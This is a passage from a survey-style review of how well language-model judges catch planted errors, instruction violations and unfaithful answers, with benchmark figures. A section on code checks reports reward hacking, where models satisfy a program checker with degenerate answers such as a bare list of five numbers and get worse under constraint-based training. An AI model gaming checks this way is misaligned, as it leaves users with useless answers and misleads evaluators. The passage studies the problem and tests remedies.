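A judge can notice an error in an answer and still not lower the answer's score. Doddapaneni and colleagues looked for such cases among the errors that had not lowered the score when the judge rated single answers. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanations and report whether they mentioned any mistake.

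| | Missed in the score | A mistake named in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 303 | 36 (12%) |
| Facts | 260 | 21 (8%) |
| Instructions | 217 | 36 (17%) |
| Reasoning | 124 | 47 (38%) |

Many of the missed reasoning errors were thus detected but not reflected in the score. This was rare for factual errors, and it never happened for the 44 removed facts that GPT-4-Turbo missed. The counts may be slightly too high because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one. Reading the explanations as well as the scores would help a developer catch more errors, but in this test it would have recovered only 140 of 904 misses.

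### Newer judges and newer toolkits

Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with images. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in descriptions of pictures and in generated pictures, then tested four leading models of early 2026 as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges missed 32–44% of the errors when they scored single descriptions without further guidance. Comparing two descriptions by set criteria reduced this to 12–16%, which was also lower than when the judges were given a reference. Khan and colleagues recommend comparison as the most reliable method.

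Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 11.6% of the planted errors in these comparisons, but harmless changes left its verdict unaffected just 12.7% of the time. It nearly always preferred one description, so its preference is weak evidence that the other was wrong.

Other researchers have turned the method into tools that developers can apply to their own judges. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) varies the judge's instructions and scoring guide as well as the question and answer. It used one model to alter the material, another to check the alterations and a third as the judge. On 250 general conversations scored from 1 to 10, GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its score for 63–65% of the damaged items and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 65–69%. Harmless changes altered their verdicts in about 6% and 12% of cases respectively. At least in the audit that the paper describes in detail, these two sets of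 figures are not directly comparable, because any drop in score counted as detecting the damage, while a harmless change counted against the judge only if it moved the score by more than one point. In that audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the format violations.

On grade-school math problems, the same two judges were at least 96% accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but caught only 41–68% of the planted degradations. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because an answer with an added unsupported remark can still solve the problem, and a judge limited to pass or fail may be right to pass it.

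*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages answers with simple rules that cut off the last sentences, shuffle the order, change numbers, delete names or add repetition. It counts the original as the better answer by definition, with no check by people or another model. KC tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten original answers in each of four languages. Excluding ties, the model chose the original 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. Reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of the English pairs and 52% of the Swahili ones. Ten answers per language are too few for stable estimates, as KC acknowledges, and an answer that loses its last sentence is not always worse. The toolkit also has nine ways to damage the record of an agent's actions, such as swapping one tool for another, but the published results cover only text.

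*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes another toolkit, suggests that people still need to check planted errors. A model edited 16 records of agents' work so that they broke the scoring rules, and people had to revise 14 of them. Three judges then recognized 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 11.

Judges can do much better on a narrow task. *DREAMS* (2025) describes an agent that runs simulations of materials. Judges check the agent's actions against rules that its developers refined on constructed scenarios. Five Claude models judged 145 scenarios, which were either valid or contained one planted defect. Each model made between 4 and 17 mistakes, and newer models did better.

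### From planted errors to natural ones

FBI shows how a judge treats a changed date compared with a deleted sentence, but not how often models make either mistake. Its averages also depend on how many errors of each kind the researchers included. For example, more than a third of the writing errors were in spelling or grammar. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons for accepting such limits: natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label.

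The results also depend on which model plants the errors. When Hassell and colleagues had two models make the same kinds of alteration, the catch rate differed by 7.5 points on average, and by 19 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on math problems. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers, planted the errors and was the main judge.

The labels may also be wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that planted errors give only an "illusion" of control, because a model may fail to plant the error and the answer assumed to be correct may contain errors of its own. In FBI, students guarded against failed alterations, but the researchers checked only a quarter of the original answers. Errors in the original answers matter less when the judge has to notice a difference between two versions than when it has to call one of them correct.

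Planted errors can look convincing individually but still be unrealistic as a set. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of the faulty programs written by a model for students' work. But mistakes in conditions and boundary values made up 68% of the model's errors, and real students' errors were messier. *Mycelium* (2026) describes a compromise it calls semi-natural errors, in which researchers create situations that provoke mistakes, for instance by withholding a document, and let the model make them itself. ReaLMistake's questions with false details work this way.

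Detectors trained on planted errors can fail badly on natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice planted mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku. One model's recognition rate in multiplication fell from 83% on planted mistakes to 20% on natural ones, and another's in Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%. In multiplication, the planted mistakes included, word for word, at least 95% of those the models made naturally, so the difficulty probably lay in the contexts where natural mistakes occur.

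Such training sometimes works. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that a detector trained on false statements planted in scientific peer reviews found all 20 that occurred naturally in a set of 1,161 reviews. The detector also wrongly flagged 22% of the sound reviews, so only about 7% of its warnings would have been right.

As with HaluEval and RAGTruth, the gap seems smaller for prompted judges. Fox and colleagues report that one judge had a paired score of 0.94 on false or altered statements they planted in clinical notes, and 0.83 on errors that physicians curated. Each note with a planted error contains only one, whereas real notes often omit several facts.

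Judges may also rank differently on planted errors than on real ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), judges assessed real attempts at programming problems and, under somewhat different conditions, programs with planted defects. On the real attempts, Claude had an area under the curve of 0.70 and Gemini 0.77, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the planted defects, Claude did clearly better, with 0.84 to Gemini's 0.75. Some of the planted defects may have been harmless, since 35 of the 348 changes to the programs' logic were in code that might never run.

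## Instruction violations: judging one constraint at a time

A prompt can contain many requirements, and a judge that reads the answer as a whole may overlook one. Researchers therefore often split an instruction into constraints that a judge can check separately. For example, "Describe our museum in under 100 words, in a playful tone, and mention the café" contains three constraints.

### Constraints that a program can check

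A short program can count the words in the museum description, but it cannot easily tell whether the tone is playful. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of constraint that programs can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, a forbidden word or an answer entirely in capital letters. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these constraints. It leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what counts as meeting them.

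Even simple checks can go wrong. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold text. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser check, which also tests the answer without its asterisks, its first line or its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. This prevents some false alarms but can miss real violations, because an answer that exceeds its word limit may pass once the program removes a line. The choice made little difference to GPT-4's score, which was 83.6% of constraints met under the strict check and 85.4% under the looser one.

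Constraints that apply to only part of an answer are harder to check with a program. If a prompt asks for ten titles of at most eight words each, the program must first identify the titles in the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) includes word limits that apply to the main text but not its headings, which raise the same problem.

### The compliant answer or the attractive one

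Language models can judge tone and relevance, but they may prefer a polished answer even if it ignores the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark that tests this with 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not.

In 319 of the pairs, the researchers tried to make the wrong answer tempting. For the largest group, they took an instruction and found a similar one in the same dataset. They then paired a weak model's answer to the first instruction with an answer to the second written by a stronger model or a person. The second answer is often better written, but it answers the wrong request. The researchers kept only the pairs on which judges based on ChatGPT mostly failed, then checked them by hand.

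With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the compliant answer in 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the tempting ones. Guessing would give 50%. Adding general rules, such as prioritizing whether an answer follows the instruction, raised accuracy on the tempting pairs to 80.8%. Accuracy reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and answer before comparing the pair. Human experts agreed with each other on 57 of 60 tempting pairs.

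Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy on LLMBar from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that, when reasoning, it often favored the answer that looked better on the surface. Newer judges do better, and in 2026 several scored 87–89% on the pairs with a tempting wrong answer. But when a judge chooses between two whole answers, we can't tell which requirement it overlooked.

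### How often judges notice a broken constraint

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on single constraints as well as whole answers. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. The violations are natural errors, and all the answers to one instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in style.

Judges perform two tasks. In the first, the judge receives an instruction, a list of its constraints and one answer, and decides whether the answer meets each constraint. In the second, the judge ranks several whole answers to the same instruction, without seeing the list. General language models rank the answers by comparing them in pairs.

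The researchers used programs from earlier benchmarks to determine the correct verdicts for some constraints and recruited 22 college students to label the rest. Two students labeled each answer, and an inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other labels. The researchers ranked one answer above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more, so they didn't have to decide whether a wrong tone is worse than a missed word limit. Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs, leaving 71.2% of all pairs.

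The table shows results for people and for six of the 22 judges. A ranking score of 1 means all pairs are in the right order, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

| Judge | F1, met constraints | F1, broken constraints | Ranking from constraint verdicts | Ranking from whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not tested |
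| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The scores for met constraints are high mainly because the answers met 74.6% of all constraints. A judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 on met constraints, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. On broken constraints, Llama scored 0.34, below the roughly 0.40 that a judge would get by flagging everything.

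The two F1 scores and the share of broken constraints together give only a rough estimate of recall and the false-alarm rate, because the published scores are averages over instructions. Gemini 3 Pro appears to have caught about 60% of the broken constraints and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures are about 37% and 4%, and for people about 68% and 5%. The false-alarm rates are so similar that a difference in threshold can't explain much of the gap in recall between the two models, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to be better than DeepSeek-V3.2 at recognizing violations.

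People also missed roughly a third of the violations in the final labels. Some of these constraints are probably open to interpretation, so a judge that disagrees with the label isn't always clearly wrong.

Ranking whole answers was harder than checking them against a list of constraints, especially when the instructions included a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions for a conversation). When checking against the list, Gemini 3 Pro had about the same F1 on broken constraints for single messages (0.69), longer conversations (0.69) and system prompts (0.66). DeepSeek-V3.2's score for ranking whole answers fell from 0.40 for single messages to 0.21 for system prompts.

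Conflicts between user instructions and the system prompt explain part of this drop. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges preferred answers that obeyed the user. On a set of instructions with many such conflicts, DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking score was −0.47, far worse than chance. These judges may have noticed the violation but misjudged which instruction took priority.

### Partial failures and unstable verdicts

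An answer can also meet a constraint only partly. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. The answers came from a small model, Qwen3-4B, because stronger models would have broken too few constraints. One prompt asked for two sentences without the letter "e". The model wrote, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." This answer met the length constraint but broke the one on the letter "e".

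Seven models served as judges, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%. But 555 of the 653 constraints were labeled "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%. GPT-5.2 scored lower than that, at 78–81%.

Lee and colleagues therefore also averaged the F1 scores for the three labels, giving each label equal weight. A judge that always answered "met" would get 0.31 on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 0.64, and Llama 3.2 3B scored lowest, at 0.44. Partly met constraints were the hardest to judge, and most judges called them "met" more often than "partly met". Only 33 constraints were partly met and 65 were unmet, so small differences between judges mean little.

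The team also tested whether verdicts changed when they should have stayed the same. In one test, the team reordered the constraints in the judge's prompt, formatted the list differently or rearranged the prompt's sections, without rewording the constraints. Separately, they paraphrased or reorganized the answers, and kept only the 201 of 282 new versions that people confirmed should keep the same labels.

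Changes to the prompt altered 2.9–10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and changes to the answer altered 3.6–7.5%. These rates are large for a dataset where only 10% of constraints are unmet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning changed 6.2% of its verdicts when the prompt changed, while two runs of an identical prompt, with some randomness in the output, disagreed on 2.5% of constraints.

These changes to the prompt or answer didn't consistently make the judges worse. They usually corrected about as many wrong verdicts as they introduced. Verdicts on whether an answer stayed faithful to supplied material were among the least stable for several judges.

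### Obvious violations

Judges did much better on violations that models had been asked to produce. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks, and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 write one answer that obeyed each constraint and one that broke it. Four judges caught 98–99% of the violations but accepted only 85–91% of the compliant answers.

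This is almost the reverse of the pattern in IF-RewardBench, where judges missed many violations and raised few false alarms. Deliberate violations are probably more blatant than natural ones. The researchers had also removed constraints on which three models often disagreed, and all three were among the four judges they then tested. The remaining constraints were therefore relatively clear to those three judges.

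The reported false-alarm rate may be too high. Canaverde and colleagues assumed that a model had obeyed a constraint when they told it to, and checked only some of the answers by hand. If some answers counted as compliant broke the constraint, the rate includes correct rejections as false alarms.

### Ten constraints, one of them broken

A judge that is fairly reliable on single constraints can be much less reliable on a whole answer. Suppose a judge catches 80% of broken constraints and wrongly flags 5% of those that were met, which is better than the rough estimate for Gemini 3 Pro. It checks two answers against the same ten constraints. One answer meets all ten, and the other breaks one.

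The judge passes the compliant answer only if it raises no false alarm on any of the ten constraints. If its errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it wrongly flags a fully compliant answer about 40% of the time.

The judge passes the other answer only if it misses the violation and raises no false alarm on the nine remaining constraints. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.95⁹, or about 13%, so the judge flags the answer 87% of the time. But it flags the broken constraint and no others only about half the time (0.8 × 0.95⁹). A model that revised its answer to satisfy the judge would often change something that was already right.

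The 40% figure assumes that the errors are independent. The judge would wrongly flag only 5% of compliant answers if false alarms always occurred together on the same answers, and 50% if no answer ever received more than one. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, since an unusual answer may confuse a judge about several constraints at once.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the judge miss more broken constraints. To wrongly flag at most 10% of compliant answers, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% per constraint. Under the signal detection formulas given earlier, a judge of the same ability would then catch only about 57% of broken constraints.

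Another option is to score answers by the share of constraints they appear to meet, as Wen and colleagues do. The compliant answer would then average 9.5 out of 10 and the other 8.75. One false alarm lowers the compliant answer's score by a point but does not fail it outright. This works for comparing models over many answers, but it is less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

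### Which constraints judges miss

In IF-RewardBench, judges did best on constraints about numbers and format. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on constraints about style or the social situation. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may suit these constraints poorly. An answer can meet them to a degree, for example by being somewhat playful.

Counting can be hard for a judge, though. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on 3,486 verdicts by type of constraint. These are some of its results, in percent.

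| Constraint | GPT-4o | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limit | 69 | 89 | 87 |
| Order or sequence | 61 | 89 | 95 |
| Format | 67 | 85 | 86 |
| Style and tone | 79 | 79 | 87 |
| General quality | 73 | 75 | 83 |
| Playing a role | 72 | 78 | 82 |

OpenAI trained o3-mini, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. o3-mini was far more accurate than GPT-4o at judging constraints on quantity and order, but no better on tone. Judges may therefore miss constraints for at least two reasons. They may make mistakes when counting items or checking their order, which working step by step helps prevent. They may also have trouble deciding what counts as a playful tone, and reasoning for longer doesn't settle that. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison only suggests an explanation.

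Conditional instructions add another difficulty because the judge must first work out which constraints apply. One prompt in MCJudgeBench is a request for a video game's age rating, with the instruction to reply only "R-rated" if the game's content is R-rated. Wen and colleagues found that judges had more trouble with instructions involving choices or sequences of steps than with simple lists of requirements. Judges also did worse with more constraints and on answers from stronger models, whose violations may be rarer or subtler.

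### Checklists and separate checks

Giving the judge a list of constraints seems to help. Every general model that Wen and colleagues tested on both tasks ranked answers better using its verdicts on the listed constraints than by comparing whole answers. It is less clear whether the judge should check all the constraints in one call or each in a separate call.

Pan and colleagues found that models judged constraints more accurately when they checked one per call than when they checked the whole list at once. With reasoning, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% with separate calls and 70% with a single call. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77% and 70%.

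However, the way they selected the data probably exaggerates this advantage. Four models first checked each full list at once, and the researchers kept only the constraints on which these models disagreed, so a judge working through the whole list was likely to struggle with them. The same models then checked each remaining constraint separately, and where they all agreed, their verdict became the correct label. Where they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 decided. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, had their judges check the whole list at once, because earlier work had found that this suited reasoning models better and cost less.

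Having the judge reason before giving a verdict has firmer support. In Pan and colleagues' test, it raised balanced accuracy by 7–9 percentage points with either method. In IF-RewardBench, turning off GLM-4.6's extended reasoning lowered its ranking score from 0.42 to 0.28. Reasoning made GPT-4 worse in LLMBar, but there GPT-4 was comparing whole answers, so their polish could sway its reasoning. Checking a single constraint is a narrower task, and the newer models are also better at reasoning.

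Taking a majority vote over five repeated verdicts also helped GLM-4.6, raising its ranking score from 0.42 to 0.48. Qwen3-32B gained only about 0.01.

### Trained judges

Training a model specifically to judge answers has so far been a weak remedy. *VERA* (2026) describes a training method that raised accuracy on LLMBar's tempting pairs from 60% to 65% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 57% to 70% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Both models still score below the 73% that GPT-4 achieved in 2023 with a plain prompt, though GPT-4 is probably much larger.

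Reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to train other models, did worse in IF-RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2, had a ranking score of 0.13, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash, although it was as good as leading general models on LLMBar. Picking the compliant answer from one of LLMBar's pairs evidently requires a different skill from ranking several answers that each meet some of their constraints.

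### Code checks and how models exploit them

Many evaluators use code where they can and a language model judge for the rest. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) describes one such system, in which programs check format, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini scores constraints that depend on meaning, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human annotators was 0.82. Using code where possible makes sense because its results don't change when someone reorders the prompt. But a program that checks only the constraints will accept an answer that meets them and ignores the request.

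*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found leading models giving such answers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question without constraints, three judges gave its explanation an average of 9.3 out of 10. When the answer to the same question had to contain exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this full marks, but the judges gave it 2 out of 10.

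Training can make this worse. Yoon and colleagues rewarded models according to how many constraints a program counted as met. On average over five setups, the share of prompts on which the models met the constraints rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell most on the types of constraint that were hardest for the models before training, and answers also became much shorter on those types.

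To counter this, the researchers gave the model a bonus for answers that would also be plausible responses to the request without its constraints. They measured plausibility by the probability that the original model, before this training, assigned to the answer. When they simply rewarded a higher probability, one model's answers more than tripled in length and became full of repetition, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

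The researchers therefore limited the bonus to a range. The lower limit was the probability of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit was the probability of its answer to the request alone. Answers above the upper limit earned nothing, even if they met every constraint. With this method, the models met the constraints on 35% of prompts and kept their quality at 4.6. The program alone had increased compliance more but reduced quality.

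Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus when a judge rated the answer highly. In both models they tested, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly better answers than the probability method (scores of 5.4 against 5.2 and 5.3 against 5.0), but the models met the constraints slightly less often (on 27% of prompts against 30% and 41% against 43%). A different language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the quality scores, using the same prompt as the judge in training. The small advantage in quality may therefore partly reflect training to score well on that prompt.

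## Context unfaithfulness: judges with and without the source

A judge that checks constraints can find them all in the prompt, but one that checks whether an answer is faithful to a source also needs that source, which may be many pages long. Some developers supply it, while others give the judge only the user's question and the answer. In the main experiment on this choice, whether the judge had the source mattered more than which of three models was the judge. Even with the source, the best judges get about one claim in five wrong on a standard benchmark.

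### How people labeled the answers

Many systems answer a question by retrieving relevant passages and writing an answer based on them. *RAGTruth* (2024) collected nearly 18,000 naturally generated answers of this kind. Annotators marked the unfaithful words and sorted them into four categories, which *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists as evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. A conflict contradicts the source, while baseless information adds something the source doesn't support. In the question-answering part of the dataset, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained at least one such error, compared with 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's.

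LLM-AggreFact combines RAGTruth with ten other datasets. Each item has a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. As *Verify with Caution* (2025) explains, the benchmark ranks judges by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets. A dataset with 358 claims therefore counts as much as RAGTruth, which supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims.

*FaithBench* (2024) contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles and adds two labels for gray areas. Annotators called an unsupported statement "benign" if general knowledge backed it up, and "questionable" if they could not classify it clearly. They often disagreed about both labels. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the FaithBench researchers chose these articles because automatic detectors often disagreed about their summaries, so the benchmark is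 harder than a random sample.

The fourth benchmark, TRIVIA+, comes from Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, whose difficulties with annotators were described earlier. It contains 3,224 answers to questions, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. Annotators labeled every sentence, and each answer received the most severe label given to any of its sentences. One answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gave the right dates and place but added "over 50,000 casualties". The source gave no casualty figure, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

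Labels like these contain many mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had four models check the claims, then reviewed the cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and three judges approved its explanation. They concluded that 6.7% of all the claims had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. One ambiguous claim depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

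The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers did not review claims where the models agreed with the label. The corrections also changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth. The new ranking isn't entirely neutral, because the four models that selected the cases may share blind spots with the models being ranked. On TRIVIA+, annotators' agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a point or two between judges therefore means little on any of these benchmarks.

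### What current judges score

In November 2026, the best published system on LLM-AggreFact had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%. The top five were all decision models, a new type of model that answers a question with probabilities instead of written text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combined two such models with a general-purpose frontier model and also reached 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson sell the resulting product. Their paper is useful here mainly because it reports how each model did alone.

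On a sample of 2,992 claims, the two decision models caught 67–68% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported ones. The frontier model caught 80% and wrongly flagged 20%. All three have a d′ (ability) of about 1.7 by the signal detection formulas given earlier. The frontier model catches more errors because it has a lower threshold for flagging a claim, and it seems no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

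The next table shows how much results vary between datasets. The last three columns describe one of the two decision models, which Hobbs and Hinson do not name. The d′ values are calculated from its recall and false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | What the judge checks | Balanced accuracy, six best systems | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers based on passages | 87–91% | 79% | 7% | 2.3 |
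| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their citations | 83–87% | 83% | 12% | 2.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 76–79% | 75% | 24% | 1.4 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Longer news summaries | 64–68% | 37% | 3% | 1.6 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 59–61% | 51% | 30% | 0.6 |

The longer news summaries look much harder for this model than the one-sentence summaries, largely because it applied a stricter threshold for flagging them. It caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported longer summaries, but it also flagged almost none of the supported ones. On ExpertQA, by contrast, the model could barely distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones.

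The labels may be part of the problem in both datasets. Seo and colleagues reviewed their sample, correcting some labels and removing ambiguous claims, which reduced the number of claims labeled unsupported from 47 to 21 for AggreFact-CNN and from 50 to 29 for ExpertQA.

On TRIVIA+, the best published judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It caught 82% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged about 29% of the others. In the original FaithBench tests, detectors reached only about 50% accuracy. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, later reached 72% balanced accuracy with a prompt called FaithJudge.

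### Contradictions and additions

Some detectors find additions much more easily than contradictions. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a detector trained to mark unfaithful words in RAGTruth. It found 76% of evident additions and 83% of subtle ones, but only 16% of evident contradictions and 18% of subtle ones. The paper suggests that added material stands out because nothing like it appears in the source. A contradiction may repeat the source's words with one change.

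A prompted judge doesn't seem to share this weakness. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 83% of the answers that contradicted the source and 74% of those that only added to it. The difference is not statistically significant. However, Chen and colleagues' percentages imply that only 27 of the 224 unfaithful test answers were in the second group, so the comparison could have missed a sizable difference in either direction.

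### One judge, two views

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran the same judges with and without the source. They changed nothing else in the prompt, so any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the source.

In one of their examples, from RAGTruth, a user asked the average cost of building a second story onto a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge given only this reply, which reads like a careful refusal to guess, found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

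Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Gemini's false-alarm rate fell from 43% to 15% with the document, and its recall, inferred from balanced accuracy, rose from about 58% to 74%. The document helped on all eleven datasets.

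On RAGTruth, Kumar and colleagues had the judges quote the text they considered wrong, then compared the quotes with the text that annotators had marked. Opus, the strongest judge, had an F1 of 0.22 without the source, lower than the 0.34 that Gemini had with it, although Gemini costs at most about a tenth as much. Without the source, the judges flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no error. This may be partly because the instructions listed the kinds of defect to look for.

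All three authors work at the company Hosho. They based the study on a theory of control systems from the 1950s and recorded 83 predictions before the relevant runs, but they did so in a private repository that outsiders could not check. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the stated criterion, and most of the quantitative predictions derived from the theory failed. The difference between judges with and without the source is much better supported, since it held for all three judges on two benchmarks with human labels and scoring rules created by other researchers.

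### Why a stronger judge can't make up for a missing source

Suppose an answer states that attendance rose by 35%. In one case the source gives 35%, and in another it gives 48%. A judge that sees only the answer receives exactly the same input both times. If it flags the answer with probability q, its recall on this pair is q and its false-alarm rate is also q. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

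(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5

whatever the value of q. A more capable judge would do no better, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases.

This argument holds only when the inputs are identical and the two cases are equally likely. In a real dataset, unfaithful answers may sound less plausible than faithful ones. The judge may also have learned in training that attendance rose by 48%, and so label an answer of 35% as unfaithful. Judges can therefore score above 0.5 without the source. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that another judge might do better, even though their three judges scored similarly.

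Knowledge from training can also mislead a judge. On questions from HaluEval, Gemini flagged 54% of the correct answers when given the question and answer without the source. When given only the answer, it flagged 20%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.79. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and then treat any other answer as an error. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

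### Rewriting the source

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) deliberately created cases like the attendance example. They took questions and passages from an existing dataset and had a model change one fact that mattered to the answer, wherever it appeared in the passages. In the attendance example, the original passages reported a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games, and the rewritten ones reported 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the rewritten passages. An answer of 35% is faithful to what the model read but contradicts the original passages.

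The same three models judged the answers against the original passages and were not told about the changes. The main analysis covers 275 questions. The judges caught 85% of the answers that gave only the false claim, but only 67% of those that gave both the false claim and the original one, perhaps because part of the answer matched the source. Each judge caught errors in its own model's answers about as often as the other two judges did.

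The judges also raised 209 flags on answers that avoided the false claim. These counted as false alarms because the automatic labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted that claim. A person reviewed 25 of the flags and found no clear false alarm. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, genuine departure from the source. For example, one answer attributed an accounting rule to changes by the US financial regulator, although the source credited another body.

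These errors are natural in one sense, because the models were trying to answer faithfully. However, the original passages presumably contain mostly true facts, so a judge will often reach the same verdict from general knowledge as from the source. The results therefore may not apply to private or unusual documents, which the judge knows nothing about. Selvam and Ghosh did not test the judges without the passages, which would have shown how much this knowledge helped.

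### What to show the judge besides the answer

A judge may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on 166 answers from RAGTruth, giving it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Its recall was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% with the full source, and false alarms rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer.

Recall alone makes this result look stronger than it is. With only the relevant sentences removed from the source, the judge still caught 87% of the errors, but it raised almost three times as many false alarms as with the full source. It apparently flagged many statements just because it could not find support for them, so the relevant sentences mainly help it recognize what is correct.

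Giving the judge the wrong source has a similar effect. When the judge received the passages for another answer, recall rose from 61% to 76%, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Irrelevant text did less harm when the judge also had the right source. Adding ten unrelated documents to that source lowered recall by 5 percentage points.

Reference answers, even correct ones, can also be harmful. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news-summary sentences that people had labeled correct or erroneous.

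| What the judge saw with the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.57 |
| A correct reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.55 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.77 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.62 |

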